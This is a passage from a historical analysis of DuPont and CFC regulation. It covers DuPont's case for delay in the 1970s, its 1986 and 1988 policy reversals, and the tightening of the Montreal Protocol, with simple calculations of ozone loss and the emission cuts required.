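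People who write about DuPont often quote its chairman, who is supposed to have called the ozone theory "a science fiction tale", "a load of rubbish" and "utter nonsense" in the summer of 1975. Greenpeace printed these words 22 years later in *Du Pont*, its position paper of September 1997. It cited the 16 July 1975 issue of "Chemical Weekly", but the American trade magazine of the time was called *Chemical Week*. EIA attributes a different version, "pure science fiction", to an unnamed senior official. The chairman in 1975 was Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, thought that public resistance to environmental laws was bad tactics. Shapiro may have said it anyway, but the remark shouldn't count as evidence of what DuPont's leadership believed unless someone produces the 1975 article.

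The industry's legal demand is much better documented, because Ward explained it himself. The makers supported a federal bill requiring the government to find "probable harm" before it could restrict CFCs, which Ward called the "positive burden of proof". They opposed state bills on the grounds that only the federal government had the expertise to judge. Neither position was absurd, since "probable" harm is a fairly modest standard and state law is poorly suited to a gas that spreads worldwide. In practice, though, a government that had to make the finding first would be waiting for research results while there was always another question to study.

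Russell Peterson, who had worked as a chemist at DuPont for 26 years and now chaired the President's Council on Environmental Quality, argued at Logan for the opposite rule. "Chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty", he said. He thought that a company profiting from a suspect product should have to show that the product's benefits outweigh its risk. He also separated two questions that the industry tended to treat as one. Scientists could judge how much ozone CFCs would destroy, but they had no special authority on whether a spray can was worth that risk, because that was a value judgement.

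The $8 billion and 200,000 jobs that DuPont cited in its economic claims included refrigeration, but much of the 1975 legislation was aimed at spray cans, which were easy to replace. Peterson pointed out that spray deodorant cost about twice as much as roll-on, and Ruby Compton, a lawyer with the Natural Resources Defense Council, suggested that new pump sprays might add to national income.

### What would two more years cost?

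Ward made the most precise case for waiting. According to computer calculations, delaying action until 1978 to see the research results would destroy at most an extra 0.5% of the ozone if the theory proved right, counting CFC use worldwide. The loss would peak in the mid-1980s, and then the ozone would recover. For US aerosols alone, the loss was just over 0.1%, which Ward compared to moving about eight miles south, since there is less ozone overhead nearer the equator. He called the effect undetectable and insignificant.

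As Ward pointed out, the calculation assumes that the critics' theory is correct. The result is probably about right for what it covers, but it depends mostly on the calculation's assumptions.

The argument for waiting until 1978 depends on emissions ending or falling sharply worldwide as soon as the decision is made, because ozone cannot begin to recover until they do. Peterson objected that writing rules takes a long time, so an agency that waited until 1978 to begin would finish much later. He wanted agencies to begin at once and use new findings to shape the rules as they wrote them.

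The word "recovery" also sounds quicker than the century or more that the federal task force expected it to take. Based on the atmospheric lifetimes now accepted, about half of the CFC-12 and a quarter of the CFC-11 released in 1977 will still be in the air in 2050.

An ozone loss too small to detect could still make people ill. A sceptic in the audience at Logan cited Academy figures under which each 1% of ozone lost would mean about 2% more skin cancer. A loss of half a per cent would then mean about 1% more cases, which statisticians could not distinguish from normal variation. The comparison of ozone loss to moving a few miles also helps the industry's case less at full scale. At eight miles for each 0.1% of ozone lost, the Academy's figure of 7% is equivalent to moving about 560 miles.

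The biggest problem comes when somebody makes the same argument again. If two years of delay cost 0.5%, one year costs about 0.25%. Assume that emissions stay level and that ozone loss is proportional to the amount of CFC in the air. The extra loss after n years of delay is then roughly

0.25% × τ × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

where τ is the atmospheric lifetime. For two years this gives back Ward's 0.5%. For ten years it gives 2.3% with the lifetime of CFC-11 and 2.4% with that of CFC-12. So five delays of two years cost nearly five times as much as one, because hardly any of the gas from the first delay has gone by the time of the last. Every one of those delays would pass Ward's test if one looked at it alone.

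Later in 1976 DuPont's estimates were lower. Jesson, using a model that included chlorine nitrate, estimated that waiting two more years would reduce ozone by 0.1%, and Reichert estimated about a sixth of 1%. At Reichert's rate, waiting ten years would reduce it by about 0.8%. These figures are less alarming than the earlier ones, but the losses add up in the same way.

Splitting the problem by country and use has a similar effect to splitting it by time. American aerosols account for a little over a fifth of Ward's 0.5%, and if every country judged each of its uses separately, all of them would look too small to bother with. Peterson made this point at Logan by describing a pool party where nobody gets very upset if one guest urinates in the water.

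### The aerosol ban and what came after it

The first delay ended in action, at least in the United States. The federal task force had said in 1975 that restrictions could reasonably take effect by January 1978 if the Academy confirmed the task force's findings. The Academy's committee broadly confirmed them in 1976. It thought some regulation would almost certainly be necessary but advised waiting up to two years before deciding. Reichert was pleased, and had some reason to be, since an independent body had recommended much the same pause as DuPont had.

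Consumers and retailers acted before federal agencies did. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and New York State required labels. In 1975 the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFC propellants, and other large firms followed. Their decisions put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Federal agencies then proposed to phase out non-essential uses of CFCs in aerosols, and their ban took effect in 1978.

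Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost 20% of the global market because of the ban. It left them with more factories than they needed, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for over a decade. European governments rejected the American approach, so companies like ICI kept selling CFCs for spray cans. From DuPont's point of view, it had lost a large market because of a theory that no measurement had yet confirmed, while its foreign competitors kept theirs.

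After the Academy raised its estimate to 16%, the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend the limits beyond aerosols and eventually to ban CFCs altogether. DuPont responded by helping to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade association of producers and of the companies that used their products. The Alliance opposed the EPA's plan, which was never adopted, but it's hard to say how much that opposition mattered. Maxwell and Briscoe think that public interest had faded so much once CFCs were out of spray cans that the industry hardly needed a lobby, and the Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, was unsympathetic to more regulation.

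DuPont also stopped paying for research on substitutes, which had started well. Ward reported that by 1976 DuPont was testing compounds that contained hydrogen, which could break down in the lower atmosphere before much of the gas reached the stratosphere. Its chemists had formulated all the main aerosol products with two of these compounds, though one was flammable. Ward said that waiting until the last minute to plan would serve nobody. By the end of the decade DuPont's scientists had identified several replacements for CFCs, but all were too toxic or too expensive.

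Richard Heckert, a senior DuPont executive who later became its chairman, explained the halt by saying that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". He was right about the market, since no customer would pay more for a new refrigerant while the old one was legal and cheap. But DuPont was helping to keep the old one legal. The EPA's proposal would have created a market for the substitutes, and the Alliance existed to stop that proposal.

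Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont's halt after the Academy's lower estimates of 1982 and 1983, as if the better news had prompted it. But Greenpeace says that DuPont suspended the work once Reagan took office, and Heckert wrote of market realities "at the beginning of the 1980s". If the halt came in 1980 or 1981, as those two accounts suggest, the Academy's latest estimate was still 16%, and DuPont would have dropped its insurance policy when the official estimate of the danger was highest.

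### Judging DuPont by what it knew

In a 1986 position statement, DuPont argued that further regulation could wait for the research because any harm would come slowly and total world CFC production had stopped growing. It also said that measurements had shown no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years. Greenpeace says that DuPont denied the problem, then delayed action, and intended all along to dominate the market for replacements. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, says more neutrally that the leading chemical firms at first opposed a binding international agreement.

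In 1975 and 1976, DuPont's argument for waiting was the stronger one. The theory was young, chlorine nitrate might have weakened it a lot, and the company was paying for experiments that could prove it wrong. The Academy also advised waiting, which is strong evidence that a reasonable person with no financial interest in CFCs could hold DuPont's view. Peterson's plan to start drafting rules immediately was better still, since it would have cost little and saved time.

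The defence is weakest between 1979 and 1981. Reichert, summarising the Academy, had told the Logan meeting that restrictions would be needed in two years only if there was still a major possibility of losing more than a few per cent of the ozone. Three years later, the Academy's best estimate of the loss was 16%. By the test that DuPont's own spokesman had endorsed, the time for waiting was over. DuPont should at least have discussed the 1975 pledge, but it helped to found the Alliance instead.

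DuPont also knew that ozone loss could keep growing even if production stayed level. Jesson's 1976 forecast assumed constant production, and in it the loss didn't level off until 2250.

DuPont's case for waiting looks stronger again after 1982, when the forecast was for 2–4% ozone loss over a century or more and measurements did not yet show any. But this didn't justify giving up on substitutes, because an estimate that had gone from 7% to 16% and down to 2–4% could easily rise again, and new chemicals take years to develop and test. Glas, the head of DuPont's Freon division, wrote in 1986 that the company had only recently "reviewed and updated" its earlier work on substitutes. By then, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the fall in spray cans, and CFC production was rising again.

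## Why did DuPont accept limits in 1986 and a phase-out in 1988?

DuPont changed its policy on CFCs twice in eighteen months. In September 1986 it supported a worldwide limit on emissions, mainly because production was growing again and it expected the US government to act alone if other countries didn't. In March 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs altogether, nine days after an international panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. The panel's report explains the timing of the second decision well, but DuPont's competitors could read the same report. Explaining why DuPont moved before them requires looking at what it hoped to earn from substitutes.

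### The ozone hole

In May 1985 three British scientists, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jon Shanklin, reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Rowland wrote in EPA Journal's *Our Fragile Atmosphere* (1986) that ground and satellite measurements left no doubt about the losses, which lasted from September to mid-November. He was less sure of the cause, but chlorine in the air had risen as the ozone fell, and he called this "strong circumstantial evidence" that CFCs were involved.

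The models that had failed to predict the ozone hole included more than 160 chemical reactions, but not the ones on polar clouds. Rowland's own laboratory had come close to noticing the gap. Neil Harris, then Rowland's doctoral student, told Brysse (2009, *Neil Harris*) that a colleague had tried to measure how fast two gases reacted, probably chlorine nitrate and water vapour. The colleague couldn't get a sensible answer, and he and Rowland assumed the experiment had gone wrong. In fact, the gases hardly react with each other except on a surface. Harris also agreed that NASA's software had been filtering out satellite ozone readings as low as the ones over Antarctica.

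Maxwell and Briscoe think that in 1986 the ozone hole changed the politics more than the science, because scientists were still arguing about whether chlorine or a natural process caused it. The public could picture a hole much more easily than a downward trend. That spring, environmental groups called for immediate cuts in CFC production, and EPA officials said publicly that only an 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up.

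### What Steed and McFarland found

By 1986 DuPont employed Mack McFarland, who could judge the atmospheric science himself. He told Congress in *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D* (2007) that he had been at NOAA studying the processes that control ozone before joining DuPont in 1983. Earlier, he had worked at York University with the atmospheric scientist Harold Schiff, according to the summary of Brysse's *Oral history interview with Mack McFarland* (2009). The industry's programme of the early 1970s had lacked this kind of expertise.

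In June 1986 McFarland and Joe Steed, a chemical physicist and the Freon division's environmental manager, began a systematic review of the evidence. They used models and assumptions similar to those in the World Meteorological Organization's 1985 assessment and applied them to rising CFC production. Maxwell and Briscoe report that almost every scenario led to significant ozone loss.

The production forecast had changed, though the models were not new. DuPont could no longer justify waiting by saying that world production was flat, because its scientists could see from the trade association's figures that production was rising again. They expected growth of several per cent a year to continue indefinitely. At 3% a year, production would double in about 23 years.

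Steed and McFarland judged that the industry should hold production at its existing level, and senior management agreed. DuPont understood that a freeze would start a move to other chemicals, because customers in growing markets wouldn't stay with a product that might run short. An outsider could have taken the freeze for a way to prop up the price of a poorly performing product.

### The September 1986 statement

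DuPont let its lobbying group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, announce a change of position first. Glas then sent out the company's own statement with a letter dated 26 September. DuPont said in the statement that "it now would be prudent to limit" worldwide CFC emissions while research continued, and it supported a protocol to do so under the Vienna Convention, a 1985 United Nations agreement on protecting the ozone layer.

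DuPont still denied that there was any urgency. It said that current emissions posed "no immediate hazard to health or the environment" and that models predicted no significant change in total ozone for at least several decades. But it conceded that every model predicted significant depletion if emissions grew to three to five times their current level. At 3% annual growth, emissions would triple in 37 years and quintuple in 54.

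In the 1970s DuPont argued that regulators should wait because the science was unsettled and answers would come within a few years. In 1986 it still called the science unsettled, but argued that governments should limit emissions immediately because answers could take decades. DuPont could have made this good argument several years earlier, since the swings in the official forecast up to 1983 strongly suggested that a final answer was not two years away.

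DuPont's statement did not mention the ozone hole, which had been discovered sixteen months earlier. It cited the steady global total of ozone instead, and the journal *Environmental Conservation*, which reprinted the text, added a footnote there referring readers to an article by Rowland and a statement from the American ozone expedition. DuPont's claim about the global total was a fair summary of the evidence at the time. Benedick (2005), who had led the American treaty negotiators, similarly told a Senate committee that thirty years of records had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes, and that the models predicted no global loss at existing emissions for at least twenty years. But the same models had just failed to predict the largest ozone loss ever observed, and DuPont should have disclosed that failure when it relied on them for reassurance.

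DuPont also asked the US government to have the EPA work out rules with a committee of producers, users, environmental groups and federal agencies, and to keep any new American rules consistent with international agreements. In return, it told the government that, with the right incentives, manufacturers could introduce alternatives in volume in about five years.

### Why a freeze would not have stopped the build-up

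A freeze in 1986 would have let CFC-12 go on building up, just as one in 1974 would have. To see how large a cut would have stopped the rise, treat the atmosphere as a single box. Let B be the amount of a gas in the air, E the yearly emissions and τ the atmospheric lifetime. Then

dB/dt = E − B/τ

In other words, the amount grows by whatever people emit and shrinks each year by a fraction 1/τ, the part that sunlight destroys.

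For CFC-12, τ is 102 years. EPA Journal reported that CFC levels in the air were growing by 5 to 7% a year. That range covers CFCs in general, so the cautious choice for CFC-12 is the low end, 5%. If the air contained 100 units of CFC-12 in 1986:

- The amount in the air was growing by 5 units a year.
- Sunlight was destroying 100/102, or about 1 unit a year.
- Emissions must therefore have been about 6 units a year.

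If emissions were frozen at 6 units a year, the air would still gain 5 units in the first year. It would hold about 150 units after ten years and 300 after fifty, and level off at about 610.

To hold the amount at 100 units, emissions would have to fall to what sunlight destroys, from about 6 units to about 1. That is a cut of 84%. If g is the yearly growth rate of the gas in the air, the general formula is

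cut needed = gτ / (1 + gτ)

The size of the cut needed doesn't change much with the inputs. If CFC-12 was growing at 4% a year, it is 80%. With 7% growth and a lifetime of 110 years, the longest that Rowland quoted in 1986, it is 89%. The EPA's 85% is in the middle of this range. The close match is partly luck, because the EPA's figure was for chlorine from all CFCs, but simple arithmetic is enough to show that a cut of about that size was necessary.

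Steed and McFarland could presumably do this arithmetic as easily as the EPA. The best defence of their freeze is that, in the models of the time, other gases people were emitting partly offset the depletion, so total ozone could hold steady for decades while chlorine accumulated. But this defence relies heavily on models that had failed to predict the ozone hole.

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut by the end of the century, and DuPont supported it. In the example, a 50% cut leaves emissions at 3 units a year against losses of 1, so CFC-12 would keep rising to about three times its 1986 level.

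### The chairman's letter and the panel's report

The evidence from Antarctica became much stronger almost as soon as governments signed the treaty. Research aircraft had found chlorine monoxide over Antarctica, as one would expect if chlorine was destroying the ozone. Zurer's *Studies on Ozone Destruction Expand Beyond Antarctica* soon described the evidence against CFCs there as irrefutable. Laboratory results also suggested that similar reactions might occur on droplets of sulphuric acid over warmer parts of the world.

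DuPont nevertheless turned down a request to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators on 4 March 1988 that the company stood by its 1975 pledge to stop production if CFCs threatened health, but that the science did not yet "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". He added that no measure was available of how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone. The passage comes from Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, which also printed the doubtful "science fiction" quotation from 1975. This one is more credible because *Du Pont* quotes it at length and gives an exact date. A separate chronology, *Additional Dates of Interest*, also puts the chairman's refusal in March 1988.

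Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by as much as 6% in winter. The traditional models had projected losses in the distant future, but ozone was already declining over heavily populated areas.

Harris worked out the trends from the ground stations. He began with Arosa in Switzerland, where the record goes back to 1926. For each month of the year, he compared the average ozone up to 1970 with the average since, and found losses in winter. He then copied out figures for other stations, including Bismarck and Edmonton, and found much the same pattern.

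Earlier researchers had missed the trend largely because of how they averaged the data. Ozone readings vary more in winter than in summer, and the usual statistical methods give less weight to the more variable months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ozone falls by 4% in winter and 1% in summer. The plain average loss is 2.5%. If winter readings are twice as scattered, weighting each season by the inverse square of its scatter gives winter a quarter of summer's weight and lowers the average loss to 1.6%. Harris thought his predecessors would probably have found the signal if they had looked at the seasons separately, although they also had fewer years of data.

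The panel also had to decide which instruments to trust. A NOAA specialist explained so thoroughly how he had calibrated the ground instruments that NASA's scientists rechecked their satellite and found that one of its optical parts had deteriorated. McFarland, the panel's only member from industry, took part in these discussions. Harris remembered him and NASA's Richard Stolarski as especially good at finding the question that would get an argument moving again.

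According to Maxwell and Briscoe, McFarland and Steed went to the director of the Freon division as soon as the report was public. They recommended that DuPont curtail CFC production, and said that the industry would have to almost eliminate production to restore the stratosphere. Senior management accepted the recommendation, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas described an "orderly transition" to a total phase-out by the turn of the century.

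### How quickly did DuPont decide?

Accounts differ on how long DuPont took to decide on the phase-out. Heckert told Bohning (1994), in *Richard E. Heckert*, that the company decided three days after it received the definitive study. Maxwell and Briscoe say it took less than a week. *Additional Dates of Interest* gives three weeks, but counts from the chairman's refusal. By the dates on the documents, DuPont announced the phase-out 20 days after the chairman's letter and nine days after the panel's report.

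Both shorter figures can be right if they cover only part of the nine days. For instance, McFarland and Steed may have needed a few days to prepare their recommendation, and management may have taken three days to accept it and a few more to prepare the announcement. But "less than a week" can't cover the whole period from the report's release, although Maxwell and Briscoe write as if it did.

Heckert's account also starts too late. McFarland had helped to examine the panel's data, so he must have known about the northern losses before 15 March, and very probably before Heckert signed the letter on 4 March. It is unclear from these accounts whether he told his managers, and he may have had to keep the results private until the panel released them. Heckert was assuring senators that the evidence did not call for large cuts while one of his own scientists was helping to check evidence that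 soon persuaded DuPont to stop production entirely.

### Did the science persuade DuPont?

DuPont has always said that it followed the science. McFarland told Congress that the company based its 1988 decision on the panel's report and its own evaluation of that report, and that the company acted more than two years before governments agreed on a phase-out. Another DuPont official, Dwight Bedsole, testified that during the week of the decision nobody discussed how it would affect the company's finances.

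The dates support this account for 1988. DuPont rejected a phase-out on 4 March, the panel then reported, and DuPont agreed to a phase-out on 24 March. The United States also ratified the Montreal Protocol that month, but DuPont already supported the treaty, and the 50% cut it required gave the company no reason to promise a complete phase-out.

The science explains the 1986 decision less well. DuPont's statement did not mention the ozone hole, the major discovery of the period. The new information in Steed and McFarland's scientific analysis was about sales.

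Even in 1988 the evidence left DuPont with a choice. Falkner notes that the panel had not conclusively shown that CFCs caused the northern losses and had not called for any particular policy. Harris, too, remembered that the explanation for those losses was still rather loose. Most of the industries that used CFCs argued that the treaty was already a sensible precaution, and DuPont could have done the same. Hoechst had access to the same report but did not endorse an eventual phase-out until December, after a German parliamentary commission had called for a 95% cut. So the report can explain why DuPont acted in March rather than, say, June, but something else must explain why it acted while Hoechst waited.

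### Was it afraid of stricter American law?

The threat of domestic regulation was certainly a reason for DuPont to accept limits in 1986. The EPA had committed to deciding by November 1987 whether the country needed more CFC rules, and its officials were talking about an 85% cut. Maxwell and Briscoe report that Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, thought strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry took decisive action. DuPont had already seen the 1978 aerosol ban shrink American sales while European producers kept theirs, and an international limit would at least apply to all producers.

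This fits what DuPont asked for in its statement and its claim to Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". The company had stopped opposing regulation in general and now opposed only regulation that applied to American firms alone. It largely got what it wanted. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* reports that the EPA's proposed rule mirrored the treaty, with a cut to 50% of 1986 levels by 1998.

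Fear of domestic law is a weaker explanation for 1988. In March the EPA was still proposing a 50% cut. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that Lee Thomas, the EPA's administrator, first called for a complete phase-out in September. DuPont had announced its own six months earlier. Congress was a more serious threat. By August a bill for a 95% phase-out by 1996 was pending in a Senate committee, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. Maxwell and Briscoe say that DuPont's officials realised the panel's findings would speed up the regulatory timetable. That is believable, but it means the officials were acting on a forecast of what lawmakers would do after reading the science.

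### Or was it the money?

Maxwell and Briscoe treat profit as the most important reason. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had earned little since the late 1970s, and DuPont had to give large customers substantial discounts. The substitutes were specialty chemicals that only a few companies had the skill and capital to make, and the industry expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. DuPont hoped to meet up to 40% of future CFC demand with HCFCs, the less damaging substitutes. Selling 40% of the old volume at five times the old price would double the revenue. Higher production costs and new plants would use up some of that revenue, but margins would probably improve too because there would be fewer competitors.

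Once governments took cheap CFCs off the market, customers could afford these prices because the refrigerant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. Greenpeace quotes Glas as saying that with $3 billion of CFCs sold worldwide and 70% of that about to disappear through regulation, "there is a tremendous market potential".

Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme, made a version of this argument, saying that companies wanted to replace CFCs because they no longer held patents on them. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had not influenced the decision, and the dates support this. American patents lasted 17 years, so the original CFC patents, from around 1930, had expired more than three decades before DuPont changed its mind.

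Profit is hard to accept as the whole explanation because most of the same incentives existed in 1980. CFCs were already a poor business, DuPont had candidate substitutes, and only regulation could create a market for them. Yet DuPont fought the EPA's plan and halted its research on substitutes. By 1986, the CFC market was growing again, which made renewed regulation likely, and the Vienna Convention had provided a way to negotiate rules that would also bind foreign producers. A limit on American firms alone would have left companies like ICI free to sell cheap CFCs elsewhere. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's support for the treaty depended on assurances that its terms would give European producers no competitive advantage.

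European producers suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough with substitutes, but DuPont gave no public sign of one. In the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, Steed warned that there were no guarantees, and described a promising replacement for an electronics solvent that had proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. DuPont was relying on HFC-134a to replace CFC-12 in refrigeration, and expected safety tests to take at least five years. Falkner adds that within about a year DuPont was planning commercial production by the end of 1990, so the company either had been cautious in its estimates or found that it could work much faster once it had committed.

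The profits also proved less secure than DuPont had hoped. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress imposed a windfall tax on CFCs and set limits on HCFCs. Because these events came afterwards, they are weak evidence about DuPont's motives, but they show that the company was taking a real risk.

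By March 1988 DuPont had already settled the main commercial question. It had revived its research on substitutes in 1986, and Falkner reports that it committed over $30 million to this research in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. Bedsole may therefore be right that nobody discussed finances that week. But Malloy, DuPont's vice-president for external affairs, was thinking about the company's interests. He argued that other producers would announce their withdrawal if DuPont didn't, and he wanted DuPont to go first and get most of the credit.

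Heckert later told Bohning that DuPont could act promptly because it had spent heavily on alternatives since soon after the problem came to light, and had worked on them throughout. According to Falkner, DuPont did spend $70 million on them in the late 1970s. But Heckert's account omits that the company then stopped this work for several years. Without that gap, it might have had substitutes ready much sooner.

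On balance, the threat of American law best explains why DuPont wanted a treaty in 1986, and the panel's report best explains its choice of a phase-out in March 1988. The chance to profit from other products made both decisions bearable. Without those products, DuPont might well have responded to the same report with another letter like the one of 4 March.

### What DuPont's scientists added

Outside scientists already knew what McFarland and Steed knew about ozone. Rowland had been saying since 1974 that continued CFC production would damage the ozone layer, and anyone could read the World Meteorological Organization's assessment. Unlike Rowland, McFarland and Steed could go to the Freon director in person and recommend that DuPont stop making CFCs. They also knew the product's sales figures, so they could explain what the science implied for it.

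They also made it harder for DuPont to dismiss the evidence. The company had spent years questioning outsiders' work, often with some reason, but in 1988 it would have had to question a report that its own atmospheric scientist had helped check. Steed took the argument to other producers through the trade association, and the Europeans came to accept limits on world production, though only at levels that still allowed some growth.

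It is harder to say how independent the two were. In 1986 their assessment supported a freeze, although stopping the build-up of chlorine would have required a cut of about 85%. A freeze also suited DuPont, which wanted time to develop substitutes. In 1988 they recommended far more, but by then DuPont had been preparing to leave the business for two years. Nobody knows what management would have done with the same advice in 1980, when DuPont was fighting the EPA and no treaty was in prospect.

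McFarland's knowledge doesn't seem to have been enough to change DuPont's position while it was private. He had worked on the northern ozone data before the report came out, but DuPont's chairman still refused the senators' request. The company changed course only after the panel published its results, when senators, customers and competitors could read them.

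## How quickly did governments act, and what did industry experts contribute?

Governments took thirteen years after the 1974 warning to sign a treaty, which would only have halved CFC consumption in industrialised countries. Five years later they had replaced the halving with a ban. Their response can therefore fairly be called rapid only after 1986. Industry engineers did much to speed up this later period, mostly by finding out that their own companies could manage without CFCs. They did less to keep poor substitutes, which some of their employers sold, off the market.

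### From a framework to a ban

| Date | Step | Years since the 1974 warning |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention: cooperation on research, no limits | 10.7 |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the ozone hole | 10.9 |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol | 13.2 |
| July 1989 | CFC freeze begins | 15.0 |
| June 1990 | London: governments agree to end CFCs by 2000 | 16.0 |
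| November 1992 | Copenhagen: they move the date to 1996 | 18.4 |
| January 1996 | Ban begins in industrialised countries | 21.5 |
| January 2010 | Ban begins in developing countries | 35.5 |

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention about two months before the British paper reporting the ozone hole appeared. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) points out that the convention committed them to little more than research and sharing information, and mentioned CFCs only in an annex. But when the ozone hole was reported, they already had a forum for negotiating limits. People who call the response fast usually count the 28 months from that report to the Montreal Protocol, but the ozone hole only partly prompted the response.

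The negotiators still based their argument for limits on the 1974 theory that CFCs destroy ozone. They did not rely on the Antarctic ozone hole, which most scientists still considered an anomaly, according to Benedick (2005) in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*. Governments took a long time to start formal talks, which opened in December 1986, but finished them in nine months.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) originally covered five CFCs and three halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Each country had to hold its CFC consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. Halon consumption had to stop growing in 1992. Countries weighted each CFC by how much ozone it destroys and added up the results, so they could cut one compound more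 and another less.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of CFCs per person could wait ten more years to comply. Producing countries could exceed their production limits by 10 to 15% of the 1986 level, partly to supply developing countries. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined. Bans on importing products containing CFCs from those countries were to follow.

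Two clauses in the treaty did much to make the later tightening possible. The 50% cut would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the members, accounting for two-thirds of total consumption, voted to stop it. Members could also tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote, if the majority accounted for at least half of consumption. The new limits bound every member after six months, including those that had voted against them. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which countries had to ratify. Andersen and colleagues count six rounds of tightening and five amendments up to 2016.

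In London, governments brought the 50% cut forward to 1995 and added the phase-out. The London text, reprinted in the Marine Mammal Commission's treaty compendium, allowed countries 150% of their 1986 level from July 1991 to December 1992. Because that period lasts eighteen months, the limit kept the existing freeze at the 1986 annual rate. In Copenhagen, governments then required a 75% cut by 1994 and an end to most production by 1996.

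These revisions mattered far more than the original terms. Take one year of an industrialised country's 1986 consumption as the unit, and add up what the country could have consumed from July 1989 to the end of 2049. Under the 1987 terms:

- four years at 100% makes 4 units
- five years at 80% makes 4 units
- fifty-one and a half years at 50% makes 25.75 units

The 1987 treaty would have allowed about 34 units of CFCs by mid-century, nearly seven times as much as the Copenhagen schedule that governments had agreed by 1992. The Copenhagen schedule allowed four and a half years at 100% and two years at 25%, or 5 units.

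### Producers who wanted different treaties

The European Community was the main opponent of limits before 1987. Benedick says its position relied largely on data from ICI, Atochem of France and Hoechst, whose executives often sat on official delegations. He also says the Americans came across an official Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. Benedick was the Community's opponent in these talks and had no reason to describe it favourably, but his claim about the letterhead is specific enough to take seriously.

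Industry money sometimes supported the science, though. Benedick also recounts that in 1985 the British government stopped funding the Antarctic mission that had found the ozone hole, for what he considers obviously political reasons, and that the American chemical makers' association paid for it instead. The American companies hoped the research would show that controls were unnecessary, but they still funded it.

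Some of DuPont's competitors had the same reasons to want an international limit. In 1987 a team of experts working for the EPA estimated that substitutes would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. A company that switched alone might have had to charge between $4 and $9 a kilogram for something its competitors sold for $1.50. If everyone had to switch, only the expensive substitutes would be on sale, and the trade ban would keep out cheap imported CFCs.

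Thirteen producers pooled their toxicity tests, but the race for substitutes still suited large companies better than small ones. Falkner explains that it required a big research budget and a worldwide CFC business, and DuPont, ICI and Atochem had both. Car makers also lowered the risk for chemical companies by jointly announcing, before anyone was producing HFC-134a commercially, that they would use it in air conditioners. The chemical companies could then build plants knowing they had buyers.

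After the treaty came into force, the European and American positions nearly reversed. CFCs brought in only 0.5% of Hoechst's turnover, and the company was already moving out of bulk chemicals. In April 1989 it decided to phase them out by 1995, and the German government then pressed the rest of Europe to adopt the same date. At the London meeting, the Europeans wanted CFCs gone by 1997, while the United States and Japan held out for 2000, partly because DuPont doubted that it could finish sooner. The parties agreed on 2000. In 1994 Hoechst became the first chemical company to stop producing CFCs altogether.

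The companies also disagreed about HCFCs, substitutes that still do some damage to ozone. DuPont and Atochem expanded HCFC production as they developed HFCs, while ICI put more of its effort into going straight to HFCs. The United States and France then defended HCFCs, and most other European governments wanted them phased out early. In each case, the deadline a government considered reasonable was close to what its largest producer could meet.

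### Did the rules lead the technology?

Benedick thinks that science and diplomacy came first. Governments set targets "initially beyond the reach of best-available technologies", which told companies that research on alternatives would be profitable. Falkner puts more weight on the companies, whose decisions about which substitutes to develop and how fast largely determined what governments thought was possible. He calls this "technological power". In his account, DuPont's March 1988 promise to phase out CFCs made a ban politically thinkable, and by the time official experts endorsed a near-total phase-out in 1989, the main producers had already committed to one.

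The order of events supports Benedick's account of 1987. Governments agreed to halve CFCs when nobody was selling HFC-134a or had a good replacement for CFC-113, the solvent that electronics factories used to clean circuit boards. But the treaty was less daring than he makes it sound. Andersen and colleagues estimate that cosmetic and household sprays still made up more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987, weighted by the damage each chemical does. American companies had replaced CFCs in these products in the 1970s. European countries could therefore get much of the way to a 50% cut with ten-year-old technology, while the United States had already made that change and needed something new.

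For the period after 1988, the evidence favours Falkner. In 1991 the treaty's technical experts forecast that consumption would fall to half the 1986 level by 1992, three years before the London terms required it. At Copenhagen, governments mostly wrote into the treaty what industry had shown it could do. Falkner's account conflicts less with Benedick's than it seems to, because it deliberately starts where the 1987 negotiations end. Benedick explains why companies began looking for substitutes, while Falkner explains why the ban came when it did.

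### The case of CFC-113

Producers and users expected CFC-113 to be one of the last CFCs to be phased out. Chemical companies warned that it would be harder to replace than CFC-11 and CFC-12. Electronics manufacturers had long called it essential, and the US military, their biggest customer, required CFC solvents in its specifications.

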